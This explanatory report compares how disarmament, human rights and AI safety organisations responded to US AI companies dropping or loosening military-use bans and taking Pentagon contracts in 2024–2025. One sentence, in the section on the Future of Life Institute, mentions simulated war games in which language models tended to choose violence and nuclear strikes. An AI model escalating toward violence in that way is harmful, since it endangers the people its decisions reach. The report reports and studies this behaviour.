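# How disarmament groups and AI safety organisations reacted to AI companies' defence contracts, 2024–2025

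## What did the companies change, and which groups are being compared?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This report covers five American ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. At the start of 2024, most of them had published rules that prohibited some or all military work. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and Meta had made its models available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

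Disarmament groups and AI safety organisations had both warned about dangerous uses of AI for years before the companies changed their policies. Disarmament groups want a treaty on weapons that pick their own targets. AI safety organisations worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Whether the safety organisations kept quiet about the defence work, or even welcomed it, is disputed, and the answer depends partly on which events they were reacting to. OpenAI deleted a ban on military use, and Anthropic wrote an exception to its usage policy and then found a sales channel. Google withdrew a pledge about its own conduct, and the Pentagon made a purchase. A person could consistently object to one of these and accept another.

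### OpenAI deletes a ban

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The rewritten policy prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted the words "military and warfare". Screenshots of both versions in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* confirm the difference.

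OpenAI still prohibited users from developing or using weapons, injuring people or destroying property with its tools, and its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that this applied to the military too. It now allowed other military work. The Intercept gave writing code and processing procurement orders as examples, and noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports US combat operations, had already speculated publicly about giving ChatGPT to its analysts. Felix would not say whether the general rule against harm covered all military use. This left the status of much military work unclear, such as helping a commander decide where to strike, which is not paperwork but is not obviously the "use" of a weapon either.

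OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Felix first said that the company wanted clear, universal principles that ordinary users could remember, now that they could build their own chatbots. In a later email he said that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security projects and needed a policy that allowed "the ability to have these discussions". The example was cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A company spokesperson said, in remarks also carried by Army Technology, that OpenAI could not tell whether the old word "military" ruled such projects out. The second reason is more informative, because OpenAI could have made the policy clearer without removing the ban. It also raises a fair point about the old text, which on its face would have stopped OpenAI from helping the Pentagon to secure open-source software.

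Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that by October 2024 OpenAI had teamed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy software quickly, and had hired its new chief information security officer from Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military contracts. OpenAI's GPT-4 model was also part of an August arrangement between Microsoft and Palantir to serve defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military hardware, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI presented this as protecting American personnel from attack, but the work was much closer to the battlefield than open-source software.

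### Anthropic writes an exception and finds a sales channel

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in June 2024 that it would write exceptions to its general rules into its contracts with a few government agencies. Those rules, set out in its *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June and applied to everyone who used its products. Under *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the selected agencies could use the Claude models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities in advance. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained in place.

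The exceptions were also limited to models at AI Safety Level 2 in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Models at this level may show early signs of such capabilities without adding much to what a search engine already offers. Anthropic justified the exceptions by citing the particular missions and legal authorities of governments, and argued that early warning of military action could open "a window for diplomacy".

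Anthropic decides which agencies qualify. A later version of the terms, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), lists the factors it considers, including whether the models suit the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. That version, dated 16 March 2026, keeps the Level 2 limit and explicitly prohibits domestic surveillance. The 2024 announcement did not mention domestic surveillance, but it listed only some of the remaining bans, so the omission does not show that Anthropic ever allowed it.

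The sales channel followed on 7 November 2024, when Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that American intelligence and defence agencies would get access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models through Palantir's AI Platform, hosted on Amazon's cloud. Most of the uses they listed were large-scale office work: processing complex data quickly, finding patterns and reviewing documents. But they also said Claude would help officials make better-informed decisions "in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". The partners did not publish a price or explain how the June exceptions would apply to work done through Palantir's software, although The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector* described the permitted intelligence uses alongside the deal.

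Palantir was attractive as a partner because its platform ran in a setting accredited at Impact Level 6, the top of the scale the Defense Department uses to sort cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the agency that grants the accreditation, reserves Level 2 for information cleared for public release, Level 4 for controlled but unclassified information, Level 5 for that plus unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 for classified information up to SECRET. A Level 6 service needs its own dedicated cloud infrastructure in buildings approved for classified processing, according to the requirement reproduced on STIG Viewer (2025), a site that republishes military security rules. Few companies have the accreditation, but a supplier without it can work through an accredited partner, as Anthropic did.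 Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* drew attention to this advantage.

Impact Level 6 permits a system to handle secret data but does not authorise any particular kind of mission. Once Claude ran at that level, an analyst could show it secret reports. Anthropic's contract and the law governed whether the analyst could also ask it to help choose a target.

The companies justified the partnership by its practical benefits. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said it would improve intelligence analysis, make departments more efficient and bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified work. Shyam Sankar of Palantir cited an American insurer that had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and promised the government and its allies the same "asymmetric AI advantage".

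In *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*, McKay described Anthropic's deal as one of a series between AI vendors and defence customers, and named Meta as one of the vendors. Three days before the deal, Meta had said that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, although its standard licence ruled out military uses. Meta argued that America and its allies would benefit if their institutions built on American open models. Axios reported that Scale AI, a data company, was already offering a version called Defense Llama.

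### Google withdraws a pledge

Google changed its rules on what the company itself would build. In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to identify targets with AI, Google published principles that listed applications it would not design or deploy. The list included weapons and any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also included surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology likely to do overall harm, and technology whose purpose is contrary to international law and human rights.

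The pledge was narrower than summaries of it suggest. In the same text, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" also left room for general-purpose tools that a soldier might use for violence. In one edition of its *AI Principles*, Google warned directly below the list that the list "may evolve".

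On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded applications from its *AI Principles*. The new text has three headings, on innovation, responsibility and collaboration. It commits Google to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The 2018 principles contained nearly the same test, but they also had a short list of applications, including weapons, that Google would not pursue whatever the benefits. Google can now assess a weapons project like any other. The only projects still forbidden outright are those that break the law or Google's terms for a particular product.

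In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave reasons for the change. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks companies could rely on. They also wrote that democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". These reasons support doing more defence work but don't specifically justify dropping the exclusion of weapons, and the post did not mention that the exclusion had gone. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's *AI Responsibility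 Update 2026* (2026) still describes the 2025 principles as the company's guide.

### The Pentagon buys

The last change came from the Defense Department, whose Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs its effort to adopt AI. On 16 June 2025 the department announced that the office had made a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. On 14 July CDAO (2025) presented this as one of four agreements, each with a $200 million ceiling. The other three were with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

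The $200 million announced for each company was a ceiling. The U.S. Department of Defense committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, about one per cent of that amount. HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, lists the same sum for Google. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* cautioned that the total across the four companies would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option. Even the full $200 million was only two per cent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the companies' interest well, unless they expected much larger contracts to follow. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), OpenAI clearly did expect them, since it launched a government programme with the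 award.

The U.S. Department of Defense and OpenAI described their agreement differently. In its contract notice, the Department asked for prototypes to meet national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" is the Pentagon's term for its office functions. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the project would transform "administrative operations", and mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. Both descriptions could be accurate about parts of the work. The notice listed no specific missions, and DefenseScoop could only refer readers to a list of warfighting uses that CDAO, the Department's digital and AI office, had drawn up the year before.

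The stated product for all four companies was "agentic AI workflows". An agent here is a model that carries out steps as well as proposing them. Breaking Defense gave the example of software that plans a holiday and then books the hotel. CDAO wanted such tools "across a variety of mission areas" and said it was buying them to get commercial technology to the armed forces faster and keep an advantage over adversaries.

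The awards did not change any company's published rules. OpenAI said that every use had to comply with its policies, and an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these prohibited developing or using weapons. Anthropic still had its contractual exceptions, and its *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* described the aim of its agreement as advancing national security capabilities. Google no longer had a weapons exclusion. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), its vice president for federal business, wrote of spreading innovative technology "across the defense ecosystem". xAI launched a government version of its Grok models on the same day, promising faster public services and help with unsolved scientific problems. Its remarks quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* included no limits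 on military use.

Protesters could therefore object to several different things. OpenAI's policy applied to its customers, and the company could restore the deleted words at any time. Google's pledge had restricted its own conduct, so only Google could break it. Anthropic's exceptions are in contracts that outsiders cannot read. The Pentagon's awards also involved the department, which had its own aims, and in 2026 it and Anthropic clashed over who sets the limits.

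### Weapons, decision support and human control

Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between weapons and the software around them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone that finds and strikes trucks by itself after somebody releases it over a road is an autonomous weapon, whereas one that a pilot steers into a truck is not. Breaking Defense noted that US policy in 2025 severely restricted, but did not completely prohibit, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation. Language models were some way from being able to do this in January 2024, when The Intercept observed that ChatGPT could not manoeuvre a drone or fire a missile.

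A decision support system analyses data or proposes targets, while a person formally makes the decision. A general-purpose model is more likely to be used here. In its July 2025 announcement, CDAO said it was supplying generative AI to the wider department through several data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested against. For example, a model might read a day's intercepted messages, rank forty buildings by the likelihood that an enemy unit is inside, and pass the list to an officer who approves strikes. This involves no autonomous weapon, and neither OpenAI's wording nor Anthropic's makes clear whether the model's supplier has allowed the "use" of a weapon.

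Campaigners judge such a case by meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The officer in the example formally makes the decision, but by this standard she does not control the outcome if she cannot tell why the model ranked one building above another, or has only twenty seconds for each. The standard therefore also applies to software that is not a weapon, so disarmament groups can object to a company that fully complies with its own weapons ban.

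### The groups

The disarmament groups are centred on Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its campaign in 2013, with Human Rights Watch among its founders. They were first concerned that governments would let machines make the decision to kill. They argue that a machine cannot weigh a human life or reliably apply the laws of war, and that nobody may be accountable when it makes a mistake. They want a binding treaty that prohibits weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and that regulates other autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions need consensus and a single government can hold up a text. Because the groups want a treaty, their main demand is on states, and company policies were a secondary concern,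 at least until companies began to rewrite them.

AI safety organisations had a different initial concern, that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended or help someone kill very large numbers of people. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These organisations have no single demand comparable to the treaty. Some do technical research on keeping models under control, others press for compulsory testing before release, and a few want development to stop. They also overlap with the disarmament groups. The Future of Life Institute organised both a 2015 letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the most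 powerful models, so counting it on only one side would distort the comparison.

AI ethics critics are a third group, although newspapers often quote them beside the disarmament groups. They study the harm that existing systems already do through bias, error and surveillance, and the power that a few companies gain from selling them. The best-known example is the AI Now Institute, founded in New York in 2017, whose central demand is that outsiders with real authority scrutinise these companies. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that OpenAI's new wording was vague and left enforcement unclear, in a comment that the institute reposted as *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare*. After the 2025 awards, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that independent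 assessment of a supplier's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf is also a safety specialist, but in the engineering sense, which concerns whether a system fails in use and whom it hurts when it does.

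## How did disarmament and human rights groups respond to each change?

Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and at least two other organisations criticised Google's February 2025 decision to drop its weapons pledge. The same groups seem to have said far less about the changes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made in 2024. Most of the early criticism came from individual academics and AI ethics researchers, who spoke to reporters or posted on social media.

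### The changes of 2024

Five web searches found no statement by Stop Killer Robots on OpenAI's rewritten policy, Meta's offer of Llama to American agencies, Anthropic's deal with Palantir or OpenAI's partnership with Anduril. This is weak evidence that the coalition said nothing, because it also posts on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, where a short comment is easy to miss. The searches did not cover Amnesty or Human Rights Watch separately.

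The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Stop Killer Robots coalition covers April 2024 to March 2025, when Meta, Anthropic and Google all made their announcements. Its chapters on campaigning, research and coalition-building do not mention these announcements or the coalition's own statement on Google. They describe work aimed at governments: a conference in Vienna with 144 states, meetings in Geneva and Freetown, and a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported in December 2024. Between September and November, campaigners held public actions in 11 cities to build support for that resolution. Meta and Anthropic announced their defence work in the first week of November, when the coalition was already busy with this campaign.

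The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on company conduct, listed Biddle's (2024) article under the heading *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*. But it was an AI safety group, PauseAI, that called a protest at OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2024, with the demand "Stop working with the Pentagon!" (PauseAI, 2024).

### The AI ethics critics

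The Intercept asked several experts to review OpenAI's new wording. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute found it vague and also objected to the timing. In a remark the institute republished, she called it "a notable moment" to delete the words "military and warfare", given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. She did not claim that anyone had used OpenAI's models there.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone could leave OpenAI free to support military operations, as long as the work didn't count as developing a weapon in the narrow sense. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming not to develop weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Later events supported her reading. OpenAI still had its weapons ban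 when it began working with Anduril and when it accepted a Pentagon contract that mentioned "warfighting".

Suchman was both an ethics critic and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which sits on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots. So someone from the disarmament side did criticise OpenAI within days, although she spoke as an expert and not for the coalition.

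Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2022 paper that warned about military use. She said that the old policy had named forbidden activities, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and much weapons development is lawful. She also argued that language models are so biased and error-prone that using them in warfare "can only lead to imprecise and biased operations". That is a serious concern if a model helps choose targets, but it is harder to apply to the paperwork for which, according to The Intercept, military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT.

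Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, responded sarcastically on X to Anthropic's November 2024 deal with Palantir: "Look at how they care so much about 'existential risks to humanity.'" Slashdot's *Claude AI To Process Secret Government Data Through New Palantir Deal* carried the remark from an Ars Technica report. Gebru was accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, but her post did not explain what harm she expected from the deal. The magazine Futurism was more specific, pointing out that chatbots invent facts and leak sensitive information, and that Palantir had won a $480 million Army contract that year to build the Maven Smart System, which identifies targets. It also asked whether Anthropic was motivated only by money while it was trying to raise more funding.

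In the remarks these outlets reported, the critics explained what the new rules permitted and whether the companies' stated values were believable, but none asked the companies or the government for anything specific.

### Google's reversal

Google changed its principles on 4 February 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objected the next day. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern business school followed on 6 February. Stop Killer Robots also published a statement, which misdated the change to 5 February.

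Stop Killer Robots argued that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had increased the risk of "automated harm" in war, policing, border control and surveillance. It warned that military AI could escalate conflicts by accident, leave nobody accountable for decisions, and be incompatible with the laws of war. Adversaries could hack or misuse the systems. People could lose meaningful control at critical moments, and more civilians could suffer as a result. The coalition also warned of biased algorithms, an arms race that makes it easier to start a war, and "digital dehumanisation", its term for treating people as data for a machine to act on.

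The coalition's examples came from Gaza, where the Israeli military had used two systems, Lavender and Habsora, with what the coalition called "devastating humanitarian results". Press reports describe Habsora as software that proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender as software that marks individuals as suspected fighters. The coalition called both decision support systems, so its main examples were not autonomous weapons, which it had campaigned about for more than a decade.

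The coalition claimed that Alphabet's decision, together with those of the other companies, made it more likely that somebody would develop and deploy systems like these two. It did not claim that Google or another frontier AI company had built either one, or say which products or contracts would lead to similar systems. The forecast is still plausible, because a general-purpose model is better suited to sorting intelligence than to flying a drone.

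In the statement, Stop Killer Robots also promised to support Google employees who protested against the new policy. It had allied itself with the workers who protested against Project Maven in 2018, and it credited their protest with helping to "end Project Maven". That is an overstatement, because Google let its own contract lapse but the Pentagon continued the project, and Palantir later took on much of the work. In 2019 Mary Wareham, the coalition's coordinator at the time, wrote to the heads of Google and Alphabet, recommending that the companies publicly commit never to work on fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners also visited the offices of Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Palantir that year with a similar message.

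Surprisingly, given this history, the coalition did not ask Google to restore the pledge. It concluded that the reversal should push political leaders to establish international law on AI in weapons, and that "we need regulation to safeguard humanity from these threats now".

Matt Mahmoudi, an adviser at Amnesty International, wrote in *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) that Google could now sell products that power mass surveillance, software that generates targets to speed up the decision to kill, and drones for "semi-automated signature strikes". A signature strike is an attack on people whose behaviour looks suspicious, and the attacker may not know who they are. Mahmoudi was describing what Google's new principles allowed, and did not say that the company had such products for sale.

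Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law, because an industry leader can suddenly drop its own prohibitions. The organisation expected a "race to the bottom". Anna Bacciarelli, its senior AI researcher, made much the same point in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*, where she also regretted the loss of responsible leadership in AI when it was most needed.

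Human Rights Watch overstated how much Google's old pledge ruled out. It wrote that Google had excluded AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, but the pledge covered only some surveillance. The group also overlooked the military work that Google had still allowed in 2018. These errors do not affect its main argument, because Google had removed its exclusion of weapons.

Human Rights Watch admitted that outsiders could not tell how closely Google had followed its old principles, but said workers had at least been able to cite them. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* gave an example from September 2022, when employees and Palestinian activists used the principles to argue against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The principles gave them no power to stop the project, which Google said was for everyday work in areas such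 as finance, healthcare and education.

EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) put the change in the context of American politics. Google removed its own safeguards shortly after President Trump had removed some public ones by overturning his predecessor's executive order on safe AI.

In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that the European Union's AI Act strictly limits some kinds of surveillance but does not apply to military uses. The laws of war still require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and the centre doubted that current models were reliable enough to comply with these rules. It described the mention of human rights in Google's new text as "almost meaningless".

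The five reactions were not all independent, because three came from organisations that already worked together on the subject. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both sit on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots.

### Did the other companies withdraw similar policies?

Stop Killer Robots also wrote that in 2024 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI "all withdrew similar policies" on military use, so that American intelligence and defence agencies could use their systems. The coalition was right about the purpose, but "withdrew" describes some of the companies' changes more accurately than others.

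It fits OpenAI best, because OpenAI deleted its ban for every customer. But a week later, Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said at the World Economic Forum that the company would keep its ban on developing weapons, according to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*. Google, by contrast, removed its exclusion of weapons.

GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* described Meta's exception for Llama as a reversal of a military prohibition, which is fair as far as American users are concerned. The exception covered contractors including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Anduril and Palantir. Defense Llama, the version that Scale AI adapted, could help to plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

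The coalition's statement is wrong to use "withdrew" about Anthropic, which made exceptions for selected agencies but kept its ban on weapons work. A reader of the statement could easily conclude that Anthropic had dropped the ban.

The word "similar" is also imprecise, since only Google's pledge had restricted the company's own conduct. Computer Weekly was more accurate in saying that the same three companies had "walked back" their policies but still claimed not to allow their AI to harm humans. The coalition's larger argument does not depend on this difference, because all four companies had loosened their rules without needing anyone's permission.

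### Demands on companies and demands on governments

The organisations that responded to Google agreed on the problem more than on who should fix it.

| Organisation | What it asked of Google | What it asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Nothing explicit, though it offered to support employees who resist | International law on AI in weapons |
| Amnesty International | Reverse the change, and promise not to develop or sell systems that could enable serious human rights violations | Binding rules on the use of these technologies, grounded in human rights |
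| Human Rights Watch | Respect human rights across all products and services, as UN principles for business require | Regulation and enforceable law in place of voluntary guidelines |
| EPIC | Honour the earlier commitments and put preventing harm before profit | Stronger oversight and regulation of AI, which it had long called for |
| NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights | Justify the change and set out the safeguards in detail | Nothing specific |

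Google could have met Amnesty's or EPIC's demand within a day by restoring the old list, but it could then have removed the list again, so several of the groups also wanted law. Law depended on governments that had reasons to refuse it. At the Vienna conference in April 2024, European foreign ministers and campaigners complained that a few powerful countries, including the United States, Britain and Israel, opposed binding measures on autonomous weapons, Computer Weekly reported. The treaty the groups wanted would therefore need the agreement of the US government, which was also buying the models.

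A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out much of what the companies were selling. Unless states extended it to decision support systems, it would not obviously restrict Lavender, Habsora or a language model that an army used in the same way. A company's own policy could cover such systems even if the treaty did not, and Amnesty's demand on Google included uses that the coalition's main demand on states left out.

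By 2026 Amnesty was pressing companies more widely. It wrote to OpenAI (2026) to ask about military uses of the company's products. In June it joined other groups in issuing the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (Amnesty International, 2026), which called on technology companies as well as states to stop supplying AI for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

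### The July 2025 awards

There is too little evidence to say whether the disarmament groups objected at the time to the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Khlaaf, by then at the AI Now Institute, criticised the lack of independent assessment. The chapters on treaty negotiations, parliamentarians and investors in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* do not mention any of the four companies. This is weak evidence that the coalition did not object, because its chapters for the previous year also left out its statement on Google.

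The 2025 chapters show that the coalition was changing its approach. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said it had originally worked only on autonomous weapons but had widened its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting and decision support systems. She described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when personal data is collected without consent and can end with a weapon selecting a person from that data. This pipeline connects consumer and military products, so a company that makes both is a natural subject for the campaign.

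The coalition also began to approach companies' shareholders. In the third quarter of 2025, around the time of the awards, it and the Italian fund manager Etica Funds launched a statement for investors to sign. Those who signed supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, so this appeal to the private sector also sought action from governments.

### Why Google drew more attention

The coalition's older, narrower mandate probably best explains the difference. A group that works only on autonomous weapons has an obvious reason to respond when a company deletes a promise about weapons, but less reason when OpenAI allows military cybersecurity work or when Anthropic supplies software for intelligence analysis and keeps its weapons ban.

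Campaigners had also helped to win Google's pledge. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven and about a dozen resigned, according to Business Standard, and Stop Killer Robots was their ally. OpenAI's ban had no comparable history. But shared history cannot fully explain the difference in the groups' responses, because campaigners had also visited Palantir in 2019, yet no coalition statement was found from when Palantir began supplying Claude to defence agencies in 2024.

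Timing probably helped as well. Google made its change last, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so its decision looked like part of a trend, and Stop Killer Robots presented it that way. The decision was also easy to explain to the public because a famous company had promised not to build AI for weapons and then deleted the promise, whereas Anthropic's exceptions need a longer explanation. That made it a better subject for press releases and the resulting news coverage, which also makes the statements easier to find afterwards.

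Even the response to Google seemed weak to some observers. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who studies military technology, told Computer Weekly that Google now felt able to make such a change without "a significant backlash or repercussions", which she saw as a sign of "a worrying acceptance of building out a war economy". She spoke soon after the announcement, too early to know what Google's employees would do. But the comparison with 2018 supports her, because that year's protest led to the Pentagon losing a supplier, while the organisations that objected in February 2025 had only published statements.

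## How did AI safety organisations respond to the same changes?

AI safety organisations seem to have said less than the disarmament groups about Google's reversal. Some did object to military work, and none of their statements found endorsed a defence contract outright. PauseAI protested against OpenAI's work with the Pentagon in February 2024, and the Future of Life Institute criticised Google a year later. The Center for AI Safety had mixed views on OpenAI's new policy and mentioned Anthropic's deal with Palantir in one neutral line.

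These responses come from only a few organisations. Properly testing whether the safety response was muted would mean checking how at least seven organisations responded to each of four events: OpenAI's deleted ban, Anthropic's deal with Palantir, Google's withdrawn pledge and the Pentagon's awards. The seven include the three already mentioned and four others. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was among the first groups to warn about loss of control, now wants development to stop. Encode is an advocacy group founded by students, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that might reduce such risks.

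The available newsletters, web searches and protest records cover only seven of the 28 combinations of seven organisations and four events. They cover none of the events for MIRI, Encode or 80,000 Hours, so it is unknown whether these three objected, approved or said nothing.

### OpenAI's deleted ban

PauseAI, which wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, gave the bluntest response we found to OpenAI's change. It demanded that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon, even on cybersecurity, which was the hardest work to object to.

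Another safety organisation, the Center for AI Safety, partly approved of OpenAI's change because of cybersecurity. In its newsletter of 24 January 2024, *Investments in Compute and Military AI*, it wrote that OpenAI seemed "to have a good reason" for the change. DARPA was running a $20 million competition to build AI tools for cybersecurity, and better tools could help society withstand cyberattacks carried out with AI. Safety organisations worry about such attacks, so from their point of view this military project might make the world safer.

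The Center for AI Safety then warned that the new policy could "open the door to other military partnerships". It said OpenAI might follow the example of Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which had already developed technology for the American military. OpenAI did announce a partnership with Anduril less than eleven months later.

The Center for AI Safety also argued more generally in the newsletter that most AI policy aims to stop companies from releasing dangerous systems by accident, whereas armed forces want some hazardous capabilities on purpose. Both the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI exempted armed forces. The Center concluded that reducing the risks from military AI would require additional effort.

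The Center for AI Safety looked to governments for that effort and asked nothing of OpenAI. Its newsletter discussed a declaration on responsible military use of AI that 31 countries had endorsed, which it said contained few concrete commitments. The declaration did not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to take part in decisions to use lethal force, and its drafters had removed an earlier sentence about keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The newsletter cited a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a more hopeful precedent. After several near collisions between their ships and planes, the two countries had agreed on steps to prevent such incidents.

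The Future of Life Institute did not mention OpenAI's change in either of its next two monthly newsletters. The first, *The Year of Fake* (2024), went to more than 41,000 subscribers and was mostly about nuclear risk and faked images and voices. The second, *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, introduced a campaign to outlaw sexual and other harmful fakes made without consent. ControlAI belonged to the coalition behind that campaign, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, signed its open letter.

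The Future of Life Institute was interested in military AI during those weeks. Two of its staff, Anna Hehir and Mark Brakel, had spoken to the Daily Mail about the dangers of autonomous weapons after the Pentagon updated its rules on AI. The institute's February newsletter recommended a New Scientist article about simulated war games in which language models tended to choose violence and nuclear strikes. That finding is obviously relevant to a company that has just opened its language models to armed forces, but the institute did not make the connection.

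At least one writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish, noticed the change. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* cites OpenAI's deletion as one of several signs that AI companies and what the post calls the "security community" were growing closer. Another sign was a January 2024 paper on the risk that language models would escalate conflicts if governments used them for military and diplomatic decisions. The post mentions the deletion as background to a larger trend, which is a weaker reaction than a post written in protest.

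### Anthropic's deal with Palantir

Only one response to the Palantir deal was found from an organisation on the list, the Center for AI Safety. *The Trump Circle on AI Safety*, which it published in November 2024, mentions the deal among the links at the end, reporting without comment that Anthropic and Palantir had "partnered to deploy Claude for US intelligence and defense operations".

The same newsletter has a full item on ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama that researchers at China's Academy of Military Science had adapted to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They had trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and that its policy prohibited applications in warfare. The Center for AI Safety noted in brackets that Meta opened the models to American defence users three days later.

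The Center for AI Safety's main objection was that Meta could not enforce its policy on a model that anyone could download. It inferred that adversaries and criminals would use any such model, so developers should stop releasing downloadable models once those models had capabilities useful to a military. The organisation therefore treated the Chinese army's access to a model as a safety problem in this newsletter, but did not describe the American military's access in the same way.

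The effective altruism movement's main online forum was another likely place for criticism of Anthropic. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many regard catastrophe from AI as one of the most pressing problems. A member posted the text of a news report about the deal. In a copy of the thread from December 2025, more than a year later, the post had one comment and 28 karma, the forum's weighted score of votes for and against.

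The commenter criticised the deal, writing that AI systems were already generating and analysing targets faster than people could, apparently without much oversight. The commenter added that Palantir's software probably also let police forces blame a machine for racist decisions. The commenter thought Claude would mostly handle ordinary requests, but that Anthropic could not guarantee this through a policy, especially when the model ran on Amazon's hardware, which Anthropic did not control and could not inspect.

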